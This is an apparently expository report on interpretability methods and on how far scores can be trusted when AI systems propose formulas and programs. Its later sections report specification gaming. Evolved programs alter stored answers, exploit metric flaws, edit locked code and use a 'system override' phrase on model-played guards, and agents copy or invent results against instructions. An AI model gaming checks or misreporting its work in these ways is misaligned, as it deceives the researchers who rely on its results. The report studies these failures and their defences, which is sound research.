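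The circuit-first strategy found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit. For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. They found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm. This one network had more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. The search for programs behind people's wrong puzzle answers had a milder form of this problem, with a median of two programs per answer.

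The labels for a second XOR network show where some of these numbers come from. One of its neurons has three levels of activation, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs are 1. A logic gate has only two levels, so the method has to choose a cutoff. The neuron computes "not both" with one cutoff and "neither" with another. Other labels differ only in cases that can't occur. For example, if one neuron stands for "not both" and another for "neither", the second is never on while the first is off. If two possible gates take these neurons as inputs and differ only in that case, no test on real inputs can tell them apart.

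Part of the count therefore comes from forcing graded activations into yes or no. A formula for the neuron's activation in terms of A and B would cover both labels, "not both" and "neither". But it wouldn't show which of this second network's 59 XOR circuits matters.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

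### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

One objection is that XOR is too easy a task. It has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs for an interchange intervention, so the tests rule out few explanations, just as four data points can't rule out a cubic. A language model handles far more inputs. One of the study's own results supports this objection, because the number of explanations per function fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions.

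They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks has to show why it would. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so they were much like another small network attached to a large one. Real models are larger than the XOR networks and trained on harder tasks. In these experiments, larger size and harder tasks had opposite effects, and it isn't known which effect is stronger in a language model.

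Another response is that having several explanations can be harmless. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If people only need an explanation to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the inputs people care about. Two explanations that agree on every tested input may still differ on a new one, and then it matters which is right.

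Researchers could also choose the simplest explanation, as symbolic regression does. Méloux and colleagues doubt this is enough, since it would mean rejecting a completely different mechanism for needing one more node. They prefer stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

To test by intervention whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually assume that this map is linear, so that each variable corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions every network can be mapped to every algorithm. A test that allows any map therefore can't rule out any algorithm, because a complicated enough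 map can compute the algorithm itself. Allowing only linear maps makes the test meaningful, but its result then depends on the assumption that the network stores the variables linearly.

### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation both predict where a planet will be. Newton's law also gives the force on the planet, which an ellipse alone does not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to test what a network had learned from orbits.

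A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star, predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet. For our solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used PySR to find a formula that gives the network's predicted force from the two masses and the distance r. The true law is m₁m₂/r². On five samples of simulated solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of them didn't contain the distance.

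The control was a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and made predictions by looking up the most similar cases in the training data. PySR found the correct law from these predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions are accurate. The five odd formulas are weaker evidence that the network follows five different laws. If the network's predictions are poor and irregular, PySR will fit whatever pattern it finds in each sample, so the formulas may only show that no simple law describes the predictions.

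The larger test also put the network at a disadvantage. The control method was given each planet's mass, but the network had to infer it from two known forces in each test system, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. The test on our own solar system avoids this problem because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The network's poor results there are therefore stronger evidence that it hadn't learned to use Newton's law.

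Three general language models also did poorly on a similar task, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, without saying that the 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were far off, which suggests that a model may be able to recite a law without recognising when to apply it.

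### Two mechanisms for the same orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how it received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. In the finished network, a linear formula could recover a coordinate from its token with an R² of only 0.86, which made a circular orbit look like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't compute a force that depends on distance.

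They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions each network received as input. To find out what a network represented, they used linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to predict a known quantity from the network's activations.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
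| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, while the network given two seems to compute the force, as Newton would. Two positions are enough here because every star in these simulations had the same mass. The data and the task were the same for both networks, but the one given 100 positions made better predictions, so a researcher who compared only predictions would have preferred the ellipse.

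This clearly illustrates how prediction can leave the mechanism undetermined, but the evidence for each mechanism is incomplete. A probe shows that a quantity can be read from the activations, but the network may not use that quantity. Probes recovered even the quantities that a network supposedly didn't represent with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the encoded force moves the predicted position accordingly.

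### Which tests exclude more?

These cases suggest an order for the tests, from the one that excludes least to the one that excludes most.

| Test | What it can exclude | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out data from the fitted range | formulas that fit chance features of the sample | x − x³/6 in place of sin x |
| Out-of-distribution data | formulas that match only within the fitted range | a different mechanism with the same outputs |
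| Intervention | mechanisms whose intermediate steps don't affect the output as predicted | several algorithms for XOR |
| Prediction of a quantity that was never fitted | explanations that work only for the quantity in the score | any explanation that implies the same value |

Out-of-distribution data rule out more formulas than held-out data only if they lie far enough outside the fitted range. Measurements at x = 1.2 would barely separate the cubic from sin x, while one at x = 4 would be decisive. LLM-SR's oscillator formula, whose last term is wrong, passed an out-of-distribution test that didn't extend far enough beyond the fitted range.

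Intervention is the only test in the table that acts directly on the mechanism. How much it rules out depends on which part researchers change and how freely they interpret that part. For example, replacing an attention head with a program is weak evidence if the network does just as well without the head. If researchers search for the map that gives the best intervention results, they are also fitting the map to those results.

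Testing a formula on a quantity that was never fitted avoids this problem, because no candidate can have been selected for predicting that quantity. The best example is the tuning equation for visual neurons, which predicted the population's spectrum even though the search used only data from single cells. However, any tuning curve with a corner at its peak would imply the same spectrum, whatever its exact formula. The forces in the orbit study are only partly such a test, because Vafa and colleagues had to train the network on some of them to get any predictions.

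The last two tests are strongest together, when an explanation predicts the result of an intervention that played no part in finding it. Saveliev and colleagues came close to this with their drug experiment on DNA methylation. For a neural network, researchers could fix an explanation and its map, write down what they expect to happen when they change a part they haven't yet touched, and then run the experiment.

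## What does a score guarantee when the proposer is not trusted?

Anyone can check that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, whether or not they trust the person who claimed it. The same is true of formulas and programs proposed by language models. If the scorer accepts only candidates with the property that researchers want, every accepted candidate has that property, no matter who wrote it or why. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, notes that in its own searches, once the checker is correct, the code that proposes solutions can be anything from a fixed pattern to a random search.

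A checker is sound if it never accepts something that lacks the property it checks for. A computer can fully check whether a set is a cap set. For an explanation of measured data, the property is closer to predicting measurements that nobody has made yet, so the scorer has to use the error on a sample instead. A reliable scorer therefore gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but only in fields that have such scorers, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes.

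A worthless candidate can get a high score by storing the answers, reading the test data, exploiting a flaw in the metric, or getting lucky, and researchers have documented all four.

### Stored and leaked answers

A program could fit the four data points from the start of this report by listing them: return 0 if x is 1, 0.69 if x is 2, and so on. Its error would be zero, but it would have no prediction for x = 3. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes language models that take this kind of shortcut when asked to infer a general rule. Their answers satisfy the checker without stating a rule. *Harmony Harness* (2026) similarly reports that when searches rewrote the software around an AI agent, several of the evolved programs contained the distribution of crashes in the tasks used for the search.

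The choice of test cases can have a similar effect without any stored answers. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on a problem about covering an n × n grid with rectangles. They asked for a program that works for every n but scored it only on perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for perfect squares and unreliable for other values of n.

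Evolved programs often run on the same computer as the scorer, which can give them access to the answers. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that one program found the correct answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Other programs altered their inputs.

The problem's own data can also contain a leak. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a quantity that falls at every step of a geometric procedure. The inputs happened to include a count of objects created so far, which reveals how many steps have passed. A function can use that count to fall at every step, even if it captures nothing about the geometry.

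*AgenticEvolve* (2026) audited 90 runs that returned full error messages when programs failed. The messages from 120 of the 131 failures revealed where the scoring code was stored, but no program used that information. In two runs, programs deliberately caused errors to send extra results back to the language model in the error messages. These programs did not obtain any hidden test data.

### Flaws in the metric

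In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score depended on an integral, which their code approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve repeatedly found highly irregular functions for which the approximation was badly wrong, and these got impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size.

Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) − 0.5 equals 0.5 at each of these points but −1.5 halfway between them. A person is unlikely to write this function by accident, but a search that tests thousands of candidates may find it because it scores well.

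Other flaws are simple omissions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that choose which tokens a language model keeps in a limited memory. One program won because the scorer never checked how many tokens the program kept. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and repeated the tests. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, an AlphaEvolve user describes a program that created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

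A perfect score can be a warning sign. In *Harmony Harness*, one version of an agent's software scored 100% for both working code and blocked attacks on 30 programming tasks, while the original version had a combined score of 46.7. When the researchers read the code the agent wrote, they found it was not secure.

One false score can also ruin the rest of an evolutionary search, because high-scoring programs become the examples in later prompts. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the trick that earned the score can then spread through the whole population of programs.

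### The best of 1,000 worthless candidates

A candidate can also win by luck alone, as the best of 1,000 equally good formulas did in an earlier example. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 625 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/625), or 0.02. About one program in 1,000 will score at least 3.1 standard errors above its true accuracy by chance. On average, the best of the 1,000 scores is 3.2 standard errors too high, which makes that program look 56.5% accurate.

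| Equally good candidates | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Overstatement if the standard error is 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.077 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.097 |

Making the search ten times as long increases the overstatement only a little. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. Variants of one formula tend to be wrong about the same data points, so 1,000 of them behave like a smaller number of independent candidates.

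Testing the winner on 625 fresh questions removes the bias because its luck on the old questions does not affect its answers to the new ones. Its expected score is 50% again, give or take 2 points. Retesting it on the old questions would reproduce the 56.5%. But if researchers test 20 finalists on the fresh set and report the best score, that score will again overstate accuracy, by about 1.9 standard errors, or 3.7 points.

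Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and measurement error has standard deviation e, then

average overstatement = (1 − h²) · κ · √(s² + e²), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

Here κ is the best candidate's luck, taken from the table, and h² is the share of that candidate's lead over the average candidate that is real. If s and e are both 0.02, the best of 1,000 candidates appears 0.092 better than the average candidate but is really 0.046 better.

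Hu and Tang measured the effect in a loop in which a Qwen language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round produces four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This is roughly as expected, since 16 times as many questions should reduce the noise to a quarter.

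Drawing new questions in every round prevents luck from carrying over to the next comparison. This did not improve the final result, but the experiment covered only one setting with three runs. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't reliably help either. New questions therefore make the reported score more accurate, but they may not help the search find anything better.

### Copied and invented answers

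A scorer can also judge an answer correctly but miss what the researchers care about. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents 111 tasks from 20 published astrophysics papers. An agent receives the data and the paper with its key results hidden, and has to compute those results itself. The scorer compares the agent's numbers with the published ones, within a small tolerance. This comparison is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the agent did the computation.

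In early runs, experts noticed that agents sometimes submitted invented numbers as a "best guess" when their analysis failed. When Ye and colleagues left the results visible in the papers, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying the numbers, against their instructions. They often did this after several failed attempts at the real task.

Ye and colleagues tested how much an agent could gain from memory by taking away its ability to run code and making it guess every answer. The seven models got between 2% and 8% right. The researchers conclude that memory isn't a serious problem for the benchmark. That seems fair for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got 5% right by guessing and 22% with tools. It is less convincing for o3, which got 8% by guessing and 16% with tools, so up to half of its score could have come from memory.

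The researchers found no sign of guessing or copying in the final runs, after they improved the instructions and hid the results more thoroughly. They also report that a second language model can easily detect most cheating by reading the agent's work.

### What different scorers rest on

| Scorer | Example | How a bad candidate can pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact execution | checking every pair of points in a cap set | the code checks the wrong property, or the candidate can change the code |
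| Numerical error | the NMSE of a formula | luck, rounding, or gaps between the test points |
| Learned scorer | a network that estimates how close a formula is to the right form | the candidate is unlike anything in the scorer's training data |
| Language model as judge | grading a description of an attention head | persuasive text, or a mistake that the judge shares |

Exact execution is the only scorer here that can fully support the argument for untrusted proposers, but it can be very slow. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), the time for one exact check was proportional to 3ᵐ, so it tripled each time the size m of the structure grew by one. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to write checking code that was up to 10,000 times as fast, but this meant that an untrusted proposer had written part of the scorer. Anyone who relies on the fast code first needs to prove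 that it is equivalent to the slow code or confirm the final result with the slow code.

An approximate calculation can sometimes lead to an exact result. For the kissing number problem, Georgiev and colleagues added up the overlaps between spheres. Rounding usually keeps this sum from reaching exactly zero, but once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that a valid arrangement existed nearby. On another problem, they compared a fast scorer that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. No such proof is available for a formula fitted to measurements, because the measurements contain errors.

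Learned scorers work best on candidates that resemble their training data, but a search tends to produce unusual ones. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. A trained classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe. The search filled its collection with strange prompts that led the classifier to label safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares answers, which was harder to fool. L2G-SR faces less risk from its learned estimate of structure because it uses the estimate to choose which formula to revise, and its results are also measured by numerical accuracy.

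A language model can judge things that are difficult to compute, such as whether two descriptions mean the same thing, but the text it is judging can influence its verdict. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training an agent with a language-model judge as part of the scorer. The agent learned to include increasingly complex code in its answers, which led the judge to wrongly accept them. Adding a check on the style of the answers solved the problem.

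Georgiev and colleagues saw both kinds of judging error in one logic puzzle, where the score undervalued a correct solution and later rewarded one that broke the rules. An evolved program had to find a $110 prize by questioning three guards, who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. A later program told the guards that a "system override" required them to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110.

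### A judge trained on the same texts

If the proposer and the judge learned from the same texts, they may share the same mistakes. Suppose a proposer gives familiar but wrong explanations for 20 attention heads. A judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's might accept 10% of these explanations, or two, while a judge that learned the same misconceptions might accept 90%, or 18.

Repeated votes, such as the ten that Yao and colleagues required for each formula, remove occasional slips but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A second judge from another company may not be independent, since companies train their models on many of the same papers and websites.

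Direct evidence for this weakness is limited. GPT-5, the judge in the *Pitfalls* study, had partly memorized a published circuit, but the study didn't measure how this affected its verdicts. Dharna and colleagues describe a related failure in ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills they require. In one experiment, the first model added comments describing its simple puzzles as needing advanced skills, and the second model repeated those descriptions. Hiding the comments fixed this. Because the second model was copying text it could see, the case doesn't show that shared training caused the error. Researchers could test for shared training by giving a judge two false explanations of the same head, one that resembles published work and one that doesn't, and checking whether it accepts the familiar one more often.

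A proposer might also try to mislead. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* that language models could write explanations that scored well and still misled an overseer. Researchers avoid this risk when they can use a test that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. LLM-PySR, for example, uses fixed numerical rules to decide which formulas succeed.

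### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to prevent the candidate from changing the scorer. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve the software around an agent, the model can read validation results but can't change the scoring code. This prevents tampering, but a model that can read the answers can still store them. The restriction also has to be enforced. In the study of limited memory for tokens, a second false success came from a program that had changed code marked as locked, because OpenEvolve doesn't enforce the marking when the model returns edits.

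*Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a language model, in which candidates may change any part of the program. At test time, the scorer replaces the candidate's data and error formula with its own, so the search can't benefit from a real improvement to either.

Another option is to limit the form candidates can take. A formula such as a·log x + b cannot open a file or redefine a list. Novikov suspects that searches over code are especially prone to exploits because code can do such things. But limits can exclude good candidates. LLM-SR, for example, had a larger error on the oscillator problem when it was limited to one-line formulas.

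Researchers can also inspect the candidates. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering*, has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes the scorer, and excludes suspected cheats from later prompts. This requires extra computation for each one, and the second agent can make the same mistakes as any language-model judge. In AlphaEvolve, a similar agent looks for loopholes in the scoring code before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this agent caught many common loopholes, but that others still appeared often during the search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to look for better ways to read Gemini's activations, also describes unintended exploits and a large amount of work to build a reliable scorer.

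It helps to test the scorer before trusting it. *Gaia2* did this by changing correct answers, sometimes in ways that should matter and sometimes in ways that should not, and checking whether the scorer could tell the difference. For a program that describes an attention head, one could rename its variables, which should leave the score unchanged, and move its attention to the wrong token, which should lower the score. Such tests can only find the kinds of error that someone thought to include.

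In mathematics, a formal proof can replace the test cases. For one problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This worked in three dimensions, but the proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for the third system, so Georgiev and colleagues checked them by hand.

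For measured data, the best general defence is a test on new measurements. This exposes stored answers and removes the bias from luck, but a program that exploits a flaw in the metric will usually do so on the new data too. The test also needs enough data to be informative. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias in a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 1,000 questions.
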